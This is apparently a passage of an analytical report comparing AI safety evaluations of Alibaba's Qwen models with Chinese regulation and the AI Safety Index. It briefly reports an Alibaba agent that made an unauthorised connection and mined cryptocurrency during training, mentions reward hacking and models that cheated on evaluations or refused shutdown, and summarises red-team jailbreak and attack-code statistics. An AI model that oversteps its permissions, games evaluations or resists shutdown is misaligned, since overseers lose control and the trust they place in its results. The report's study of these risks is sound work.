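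Claude and GPT models had low risk scores all year, so Qwen's fall from a spike also doesn't mean that it reached their level. Both families included some of the most capable models in biology. OpenAI's o4-mini was one of the four models that beat human experts at troubleshooting protocols, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of two that beat them at planning cloning experiments. The safeguards on Claude and GPT must therefore account for much of their low risk.

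On StrongReject, only Claude and GPT models consistently scored above 80, so at least one Qwen model scored 80 or lower. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview's near-perfect jailbreak score in the July 2026 Index is compatible with this, since the later model may well be better defended and the two tests use different attacks. A good result on one jailbreak test isn't enough to establish how well a model resists jailbreaks in general.

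The improvement that Concordia AI described in Qwen did not extend to loss of control. Across all developers, the highest Risk Index in that area rose by 50% in a year, compared with 38% for biological risk, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risk. Loss of control is also the hardest of the four to test. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but an honesty test would probably have missed Alibaba's ROME agent mining cryptocurrency during training, because nobody had asked ROME what it was doing.

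### What changed in 2026

In its report on the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, Concordia AI mainly found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Misuse means people using a model to do harm, such as a cyberattack. Qwen showed a similar split in 2025, when its risk fell in the three areas that involve misuse.

On 19 July Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the monitor at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August it reported that "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold".

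That is a much bigger change than any in the first report, where the largest rise over a year was 50%. Models became more capable in 2026, but the jump also coincided with a new version of the monitor. If Concordia AI introduced harder tests or a new way of calculating the index, that could explain part of the jump. It's safer to compare models within version 2.0 than to compare a model's old index with a new one.

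The August finding is also weak evidence about Qwen in particular. In 2025 the industry's highest Risk Index rose in all four areas, while Qwen's own index fell in three of them. An industry-wide rise could again have come mostly from other developers.

Alibaba has since released a stronger model, Qwen4-Max, which it claims outperforms Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba said it had upgraded the model's security measures after incidents that raised concerns about the cyber risks of open-weight models. It kept the model's weights private but promised to release smaller versions.

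If Alibaba's claim about coding is right, the model's cyber Capability Score is likely to be higher than its predecessors', because skill at writing software also helps with attacking it. The new safeguards would then have to be considerably better to keep the Risk Index from rising.

### What the Risk Index leaves out

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large Chinese research institute, wrote a risk management framework that covers risk more broadly than the monitor. It considers the environment where someone uses the model, the source of the threat, and the capabilities that would enable the harm. The monitor's Risk Index mainly covers capabilities and the model's own defences.

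Alibaba could block an attacker who uses Qwen3-Max on its servers, but not one who has downloaded an open-weight model. Concordia AI found in 2025 that open-weight models were generally about as capable and safe as closed ones, but it compared the models as released, not versions that users had retrained.

Concordia AI has since addressed open-weight models separately in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which sets out an approach to managing their risks. Brian Tse is Concordia AI's chief executive.

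The Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the 2025 framework in its risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested seven areas, including persuasion, self-replication and collusion between models, three topics that don't have their own areas in the monitor. It also compared models with a "yellow line", an early warning threshold. No model crossed the line for cyberattacks, but the laboratory couldn't rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

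A threshold like this can show whether the riskiest model is now dangerous or only closer to being so. The 31% rise in cyber risk in the 2025 Risk Index could not show this.

High scores on knowledge tests can also exaggerate what a model can do in a real attack. Researchers at the laboratory and two other Chinese institutions built PACEbench, a set of more realistic hacking tasks, and tested seven frontier models on it. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, the models completed some simple tasks but did much worse on networks of several computers, and none got past real defences such as web firewalls.

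That was in 2025, and newer models may well do better. The laboratory added 17 harder scenarios to PACEbench for the next version of its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

### A government think tank's tests of Qwen

Some of the most specific evidence on Qwen's cyber risk comes from another Chinese tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has a central role in national AI standards. In 2025 it rated 15 open-source coding models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were from Z.ai and two were from DeepSeek.

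| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT anonymised most of its results, so readers can't look up a particular Qwen model. But 11 of the 15 models were rated medium or high risk. Six of the 15 came from Z.ai and DeepSeek and the other nine from Alibaba, so at least five of Alibaba's models were rated medium or high risk. Alibaba could have made both, one or neither of the two high-risk models.

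For these ratings, CAICT had people without expertise ask the models for attack code. They got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes. If CAICT counted every model equally, these figures reflect Alibaba's models more than the other two companies', because most of the models were Qwen.

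These results are compatible with Concordia AI's finding that Qwen's cyber risk fell during 2025, since a model can be safer than its predecessors and still help an attacker too often. CAICT also tested specialised coding models, which may have weaker safeguards than Alibaba's general chatbots.

By hiding the names, CAICT removes most of the pressure a public scorecard creates. It depends on companies to take part in its tests, and publishing a list of high-risk products might discourage them. Alibaba can learn privately which of its models did badly and fix them, but in the meantime its customers won't know which ones to avoid.

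CAICT's report can't replace Concordia AI's monitor in the other three areas. It doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons, and it rates loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considers the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term.

### Concordia AI's reporting on Chinese companies

Concordia AI publishes an annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*. The 2026 edition came out on 14 July, with an interactive companion website. Concordia AI also publishes a newsletter on Chinese policy, research and company practice.

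The newsletter describes what an organisation has done and interprets the implications. It sometimes criticises, as when it called it surprising that CAICT had left out chemical and biological risks, since CAICT's president had stressed them in public. But it doesn't measure organisations against a fixed list of criteria, so readers who want to rank Alibaba against Tencent have to make the comparison themselves.

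This approach can pick up Chinese commitments that Western scorecards largely ignore. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments. Such pledges are weak evidence of what any company does, Chinese or not.

In September and October 2026 the headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter mentioned safety measures at four of Alibaba's Chinese competitors:

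- ByteDance set up a new safety department.
- Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages.
- DeepSeek worked on reducing reward hacking by its agents.
- Moonshot AI restricted cyberattack uses of Kimi.

None of the headlines mentioned Alibaba. This is consistent with The Straits Times' report that Alibaba strengthened the security of Qwen4-Max after Tencent and Moonshot had made similar moves. But it proves little, because editors pick headlines for novelty and Alibaba may have done similar things earlier or more quietly.

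Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, after the Shanghai conference, that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules. The AI Safety Index's reviewers made much the same criticism of Alibaba in July.

### Concordia AI's ties to the companies it tests

Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise, but it works closely with people whose models it might have to criticise. The clearest case is the 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, which has five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.ai.

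Z.ai competes directly with Alibaba. If the collaboration affected Concordia AI's judgement, Concordia AI could be too generous to Z.ai, which would make Alibaba look worse by comparison. So even if a Beijing organisation might be lenient towards Chinese companies in general, it wouldn't necessarily favour Alibaba.

The 2025 results also show little sign of national favouritism. Concordia AI found that two American families, Claude and GPT, had the lowest and steadiest risk, and publicly named Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Hunyuan for spikes or steep rises. A rater that wanted to please Chinese developers could have left out the comparison between families. Two state newspapers, *People's Daily* and one owned by the Xinhua news agency, still reported on the monitor.

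Concordia AI also has links abroad, which give it a reputation to protect among foreign researchers. For example, it co-hosted a workshop on AI and cybersecurity in Singapore with a university there and a research centre at Berkeley.

### How the results compare with the AI Safety Index

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both Concordia AI's monitor and the AI Safety Index. The monitor's results are evidence that these companies don't do well in the Index mainly because they publish a lot, since a developer can't raise its model's refusal rate by publishing more.

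The monitor's and the Index's results for Alibaba and DeepSeek also agreed fairly well in 2025. Both companies' models showed a spike followed by a fall, and the companies got almost the same score in the December Index. By July 2026 Alibaba was well ahead of DeepSeek.

The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the raters use some of the same tests. The Center for AI Safety, whose tests are one of the Index's four benchmark collections, helped create both WMDP and MASK. If MASK is a poor test of honesty, it could skew both Concordia AI's and the Index's ratings in the same direction.

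A better Risk Index score would do little to raise Alibaba's grades. The current harms domain does not include Concordia AI's results among its benchmarks, and those results would not help with Alibaba's F in risk assessment either. Concordia AI can test an open-weight model without permission, so its results can't show that Alibaba looked for these dangers before release.

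## Whether the scoring suits Chinese companies

Alibaba could reasonably complain that reviewers for the AI Safety Index judge companies mostly on what they publish, though it doesn't seem to have done so in public. A Chinese developer answers mainly to regulators, who keep its filings and security assessments private. If Alibaba had tested Qwen carefully for dangerous abilities and told only the government, the reviewers would have seen the same blank entries and could have given it the same F for risk assessment.

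The Future of Life Institute accepts part of this argument. It told its reviewers that a fair comparison between Chinese and American companies is "challenging", and that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things. But it graded all nine companies on the same scales. Its summary of Chinese law suggests that full compliance with that law would not fill the biggest gaps in Alibaba's record.

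### What Chinese regulators require

The grading sheets sort Chinese rules into five kinds.

| Kind of rule | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| National laws and regulations | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) | Binding, with heavy penalties |
| Local regulations | Shenzhen's AI regulation (2022) | Binding, but mostly through incentives such as subsidies |
| Technical standards | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services | Voluntary, but regulators use them to judge compliance |
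| Drafts | A Shanghai standard on testing large models | None yet, though companies often prepare for them |
| Policy guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | None, though ignoring it can cost a company official support |

The national rules matter most to Alibaba. They require companies to file their algorithms with regulators, assess a service's security before launch, label generated content, keep records of where training data came from and make their models refuse certain requests. Regulators can fine companies up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, suspend a service or remove an app from stores.

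GB/T 45654-2025 sets out how to do the security assessment that national rules require, and in practice it is close to compulsory. Regulators can't punish Alibaba for ignoring the standard itself, but they can decide that the company has failed the assessment.

A regulator can therefore force Alibaba to meet its requirements, but nobody can force an American company to follow its own voluntary policy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The Institute's staff wrote that it wasn't obvious whether companies were more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft laws and standards that are not yet in force.

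These rules helped Alibaba most clearly on content labels, where it received a "Yes" for watermarking and its best entry under information sharing. The rules on refusals may also have helped indirectly, since a company that must make its model refuse some requests has probably become good at training refusals in general. Qwen did well on the benchmarks that measure refusals.

For safety frameworks, the reviewers also gave a little credit to companies that had signed relevant safety commitments but published no framework. Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, so the relevant one for Alibaba is probably the pledge among Chinese developers. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

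### How the method disadvantages Alibaba

The grading sheets for risk assessment quote new laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and how far outside evaluators took part. The Index's reviewers can therefore read the documents these laws require, but not most of those required by Chinese law. As a result, two companies that obeyed their own country's law equally well could have very different grading sheets.

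The Future of Life Institute also seems to treat compliance by Chinese and Western companies differently. It played down Alibaba's rating as a product of Chinese regulation. Yet it observed that five Western companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and it still gave them credit. Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises but are becoming legal duties. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account.

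Scorecards would be fairer if they judged what a company did and ignored its motives. Alibaba would then get full credit for labelling its content, and Anthropic for its framework, whether or not the law required them. This would help Alibaba only a little, because its main problem is the lack of evidence on the most severe dangers.

The Institute itself concluded in July that self-governance is no longer enough and that AI safety needs outside verification. A Chinese security assessment before launch is at least an attempt at that. Alibaba received almost no credit for it in the risk assessment domain, where the Institute told reviewers that neither national laws nor voluntary technical standards applied.

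Language could be another disadvantage. The Institute says it used consistent search protocols for every company, but the same search will find less about a company that publishes partly in Chinese. Its account of the method doesn't mention searching in Chinese. Its list of binding Chinese rules also appears to include the 2023 measures on generative AI twice, under slightly different names, so a specialist in Chinese law probably didn't check the summary carefully.

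Yi Zeng, one of the seven reviewers, is based in Beijing and could have pointed out missing Chinese evidence to the Institute. But outsiders can't tell which domains he graded or whether his marks for Alibaba differed from the other reviewers'.

The staff probably didn't overlook many published test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters story about a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

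The 3.6% figure probably makes the developers look worse than they are, because it counts a minor model from 2021 the same as a current flagship. It also combines nine companies, so Alibaba's own share could be higher or lower. The companies may have run more tests privately. Even so, an independent search also found very little, which makes it more likely that Alibaba's entries are blank because it published little, rather than because the Institute's staff missed something.

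### The same advice for three companies

In July, the Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word. It advised each company to publish a full safety framework and governance structure, do its own safety research instead of deferring to regulators, and set up and publicise a whistleblower policy.

The last recommendation doesn't fit Alibaba. The Institute explained that the company has no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel, "even absent reported incidents". But Alibaba has a reported incident, the dismissal of Ms Zhou, which the reviewers criticise in the same report. Its Code of Ethics also gives employees a Compliance Officer to report to. The Institute evidently wrote the passage with Z.ai or DeepSeek in mind, since neither has a reported case, and reused it for Alibaba.

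The advice about research is harder to assess. The Institute called it "complete passivity" to defer entirely to government guidance on keeping control of highly advanced AI. It also praised Alibaba for its two layers of safety work, one in the Qwen team and one in the company's security team. These teams may do nothing about the long-term dangers the Institute has in mind, but it would have been useful for the Institute to say so and to specify what research it wanted from them.

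The Institute had given Alibaba more specific advice in December, when it told the company to answer the survey and improve its benchmark scores. Alibaba improved its scores but did not answer the survey. The July recommendations address larger problems, but a safety manager at Alibaba would learn less from them about how the company's record differs from DeepSeek's.

The repetition is embarrassing for the Institute, but it's weak evidence that the grades were careless. The panel did score the three companies differently. DeepSeek got 0.47 to Alibaba's 0.87, and Alibaba did better than both others in governance. Their largest gap is the same, since none has published a safety framework.

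Some of the recommendations to Western companies were careless too. Two of xAI's three largely repeat each other, and Google DeepMind and Meta got an identical sentence about making their thresholds measurable. But no two Western companies got the same full set. The first recommendation to the three Chinese companies included a remark about China's regulatory environment, so the Institute seems to have written one set of advice for China and given it to all three.

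### Dangers that Chinese rules don't cover

The best reply to Alibaba's complaint is that, according to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, such as help with biological weapons, or specifies how companies should assess them.

If reviewers could read every document Alibaba has filed, they would learn about its content labels, its training data and the requests Qwen has to refuse. They probably wouldn't find a test of whether Qwen could help someone make a biological weapon, because no rule requires one. Alibaba may have run such tests anyway, but if so, it chose not to disclose them and could publish a summary at any time.

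Local rules don't fill the gap either. Shenzhen requires high-risk AI applications to be assessed in advance but doesn't specify which risks the assessment should cover, and its regulation doesn't apply to Qwen because Alibaba is based in Zhejiang province. The draft Shanghai standard comes closer. It lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and self-improvement as possible dangers of large models, but the tests it would require cover only cyberattacks, including malicious code, phishing emails and password cracking.

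China's non-binding guidance is much closer to what the Index measures. Framework 2.0 warns that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also recommends that developers test their models regularly, including for signs that people could lose control of them.

This weakens the argument that the Index holds Alibaba to purely Western expectations. The government's own experts recommend tests for several of the same dangers, and the July sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for Qwen 3.5 Max under both "biological and chemical weapons" and "cyberattacks", so a Chinese reviewer using only Chinese guidance would find the same gaps.

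Some Chinese officials and experts also think current practice is inadequate. CAICT, a state think tank, says in the preface to its AI safety governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), that traditional management mechanisms are hard to adapt to AI and that industry urgently needs a comprehensive framework for action. This is fairly close to the Institute's first recommendation, although CAICT means a shared framework for the whole industry.

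Other official priorities differ more from the Index's. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports on an article in which Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six risks from AI. Political security came first, including the use of deepfakes to spread rumours and turn people against the state. Cyberattacks came second, and he cited Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making them easier. The other four were leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies on technology, strain on social governance and changes in warfare. His list has no separate entry for biological weapons or loss of control.

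The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a company can do a lot of what Chinese officials call AI safety work and get no credit in the Index. Much of that work concerns political content, which many people outside China would call censorship. The Institute made a value judgement in leaving it out, but a defensible one for an index concerned with severe harm to people. Leaving out biological weapons because a company's regulator hadn't asked about them would be much harder to defend.

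### Testing the objection with numbers

Chinese companies score about the same on the Index as Western companies with similarly weak policies, which suggests that the Index is not strongly biased against them. In July, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek averaged 0.74, while Meta, xAI and Mistral, the Western companies outside the top three, averaged 0.77. The Future of Life Institute also points out that the three companies that failed overall come from three different continents.

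Nationality alone doesn't explain which companies scored lowest. Mistral, which operates under European law and signed both the EU code and the Seoul commitments, came last. xAI, an American company that has published a safety framework, also finished behind Alibaba. However, six companies are too few to rule out a small bias, and Meta's score strongly affects the Western average.

A second test drops information sharing, the domain with the most indicators based on foreign pledges. The table averages the values of the July letter grades. The results are lower than the published scores because the Institute averages the underlying numerical scores instead.

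| Company | All six domains | Without information sharing | Current harms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.40 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.80 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.48 | 1.7 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the information sharing domain lowers Alibaba's average from 0.68 to 0.62 and leaves the order of the nine companies unchanged. Information sharing was Alibaba's second-best domain, so the pledges in it can't be the main reason for the company's low overall grade.

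This test has a serious limit. Dropping one domain doesn't remove the advantage of companies that publish a lot, because most of the other domains depend on disclosure too. Reviewers can assess a company's dangerous capability evaluations, safety framework or whistleblowing policy only if it publishes something about them.

The current harms score depends least on what a company publishes, since outsiders run the benchmarks. Alibaba does much better in this domain. It ties with Z.ai and trails OpenAI and Google DeepMind by 0.3 points and Anthropic by one point. Across the other five domains, Anthropic's average lead over Alibaba is about two points. This supports the view that the Index makes Alibaba look worse where reviewers have to rely on the company's own documents.

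But the same pattern may arise because Alibaba does well at the kind of safety work its government checks and badly at the rest. Models score well on the benchmarks mostly by refusing plainly harmful requests, and Chinese regulators also care about refusals. Alibaba's poor result on hazardous virology questions fits this explanation. So do Concordia AI's tests, which don't rely on disclosure and in 2025 found consistently low risk only in the Claude and GPT families.

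Even if Alibaba has good practices that it keeps private, publishing them would probably not transform its grade. If it had matched Meta's July grades in risk assessment (D+) and safety frameworks (C-), its overall score would have risen by about 0.38 to 1.25, a D. That is just below Meta's 1.32 and less than half of Anthropic's 2.66. To catch up with the leaders, Alibaba would need private practices far better than Meta's public ones, and there is no evidence that it has them.

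### What critics have said

The clearest published criticism of the July grades came from Mistral, a European company. In an AFP story carried by NDTV, Mistral said the Index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing models. AFP explained that Mistral releases open models, while many of its competitors develop closed ones. AFP added that the three Chinese companies also produce open models and finished in the bottom half.

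Mistral's objection might therefore apply to Alibaba, in which case its nationality would be irrelevant. But only one indicator, on safeguards against fine-tuning, directly penalises a company for publishing its weights. Mistral also did badly on benchmarks and had published no tests for dangerous capabilities, and a company can avoid both problems and still publish its weights. OpenAI, for example, tested its open model gpt-oss before release. The objection is even weaker for Alibaba, which keeps its strongest models closed.

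The same AFP story swapped two Chinese companies' rankings, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. Readers who relied on it would have thought Z.ai, the Chinese company that answered the survey, had done worse than DeepSeek, which ignored it.

Alibaba does not seem to have responded publicly to its grades in either edition, though it quickly denied the American allegations about military work. Its silence about the Index could mean that it sees little commercial harm in a D-. No Chinese official or academic seems to have published a detailed rebuttal either, so the case for Alibaba has to rest mostly on the Institute's own concessions.

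Chinese diplomats have made a more general argument that could explain some of the reluctance. After several prominent Americans warned about AI in September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should play the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). A Chinese company might reasonably doubt that it has to answer to an American campaign group, though Z.ai did respond to the survey.

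A Chinese company can adopt a practice that began elsewhere. Safety frameworks began in the United States in 2023, and companies in other countries have since published their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by an American nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 12 developers with frameworks, including Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. None of the 12 is Chinese. Naver and G42 published frameworks even though they have far less influence on frontier AI than Alibaba.

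### China's new safety framework

On 14 September 2026, more than three months after the Institute stopped collecting evidence, China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, drew it up with participation from research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. The new version updates the framework's classification of risks and its recommended safeguards.

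The Korean news site OhmyNews published a more detailed commentary, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. The biggest structural change is that AI agents and AI-controlled robots now have their own risk categories. The committee also added a five-level risk scale, plans for regulatory sandboxes (controlled trials of companies' products under relaxed rules), and an analysis of models that cheated on evaluations or refused to shut down.

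Under an appendix on agents, a company should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When the company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to how an employer hires, supervises and dismisses staff.

Alibaba has had an incident of this kind. During training, its ROME agent made an unauthorised outside connection and mined cryptocurrency. Strict limits on the agent's permissions would probably have blocked both. A reviewer could now check whether Alibaba follows the Chinese recommendations on agents, which would test the company against Chinese expectations that are relevant to loss of control.

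The new framework would not have changed Alibaba's July grades much. It makes recommendations, according to the foreign ministry, and the Institute would presumably classify it as policy guidance, like version 2.0. The finding that no binding Chinese rule covers frontier risks would still stand. The framework also includes some concerns that the Index doesn't share, such as the danger that foreign export controls will cut off supplies, which the committee treats as a risk inherent in AI.

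The framework's effects are more likely to come later. OhmyNews describes it leading first to national standards, then to rules for each industry, and finally to procedures inside companies. If TC260 turned the recommendations on dangerous capabilities into a technical standard, regulators could use it to judge the security assessments that companies already have to pass. Alibaba would then have a strong reason to test Qwen for those capabilities.

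The five-level scale could also give Alibaba a starting point for the safety framework it lacks. The company would still have to define which abilities would put a Qwen model at each level, and what it would do at that level.

However, a new duty to report to regulators wouldn't improve Alibaba's grade by itself. If the company ran the tests and the government kept the results private, the reviewers would again have nothing to read, and Alibaba could still get an F for risk assessment even if it had become safer.

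### Indicators that could accept evidence from regulators

The Institute has asked policymakers and researchers to help make its comparisons between countries more reliable. For several of its indicators, it could accept evidence that a company gives to its regulator, if the company also publishes a short account of what the regulator examined.

| Indicator | What reviewers look for now | What could also count |
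|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Methods and results in documents released with the model | A regulator's or approved laboratory's statement of which dangers the company tested |
| Pre-deployment external safety testing | Tests by independent experts | A government assessment before launch, if the company names the assessor and the dangers covered |
| G7 reports, the EU code and the Seoul commitments | Participation in each scheme | Any pledge or report to a public body, with terms that outsiders can check |
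| Serious incident reporting | Public commitments and record of reporting to governments | The yearly number and type of reports filed with the regulator |

The Index's entries for Anthropic and OpenAI already include cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Reviewers can't inspect everything the testers saw, but they can read a summary. Alibaba could publish a similar summary of a Chinese assessment.

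Reviewers would also need to know how independent the assessor was. The Future of Life Institute revised its 2026 survey to ask companies about their financial ties to outside evaluators, any role in each other's governance, and commercial dependence. The same questions would work for a Chinese state laboratory, and would matter for an assessor like CAICT, which relies on companies to volunteer for its tests.

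The requirement to name the dangers covered is the most important condition. Without it, Alibaba could get credit for biological weapons tests by citing a government check that covered only content labels. The Institute's staff came close to that mistake when they recorded the labelling law as evidence of Alibaba's own watermarking.

The changes would probably raise Alibaba's score modestly. If a reviewer weighted the indicators in each domain equally, and new evidence moved Alibaba from an F to a C on pre-deployment testing, dangerous capability evaluations and the three pledges, its overall score would rise from 0.87 to about 1.08, a D. About 0.11 of that gain would come from risk assessment and 0.10 from information sharing. Z.ai and DeepSeek could gain from the same changes, so Alibaba's rank might not move.

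Some indicators shouldn't change. Developers publish system prompts and behaviour specifications so that users can understand how a model should behave, and filing them only with a regulator wouldn't help users. Employees also need to be able to read a whistleblower policy before they can rely on it.

Alibaba could act without waiting for the Institute to make revisions. Z.ai, which works under the same national rules, described its emergency procedures in its published survey answers, so Chinese law evidently allowed it to do that.
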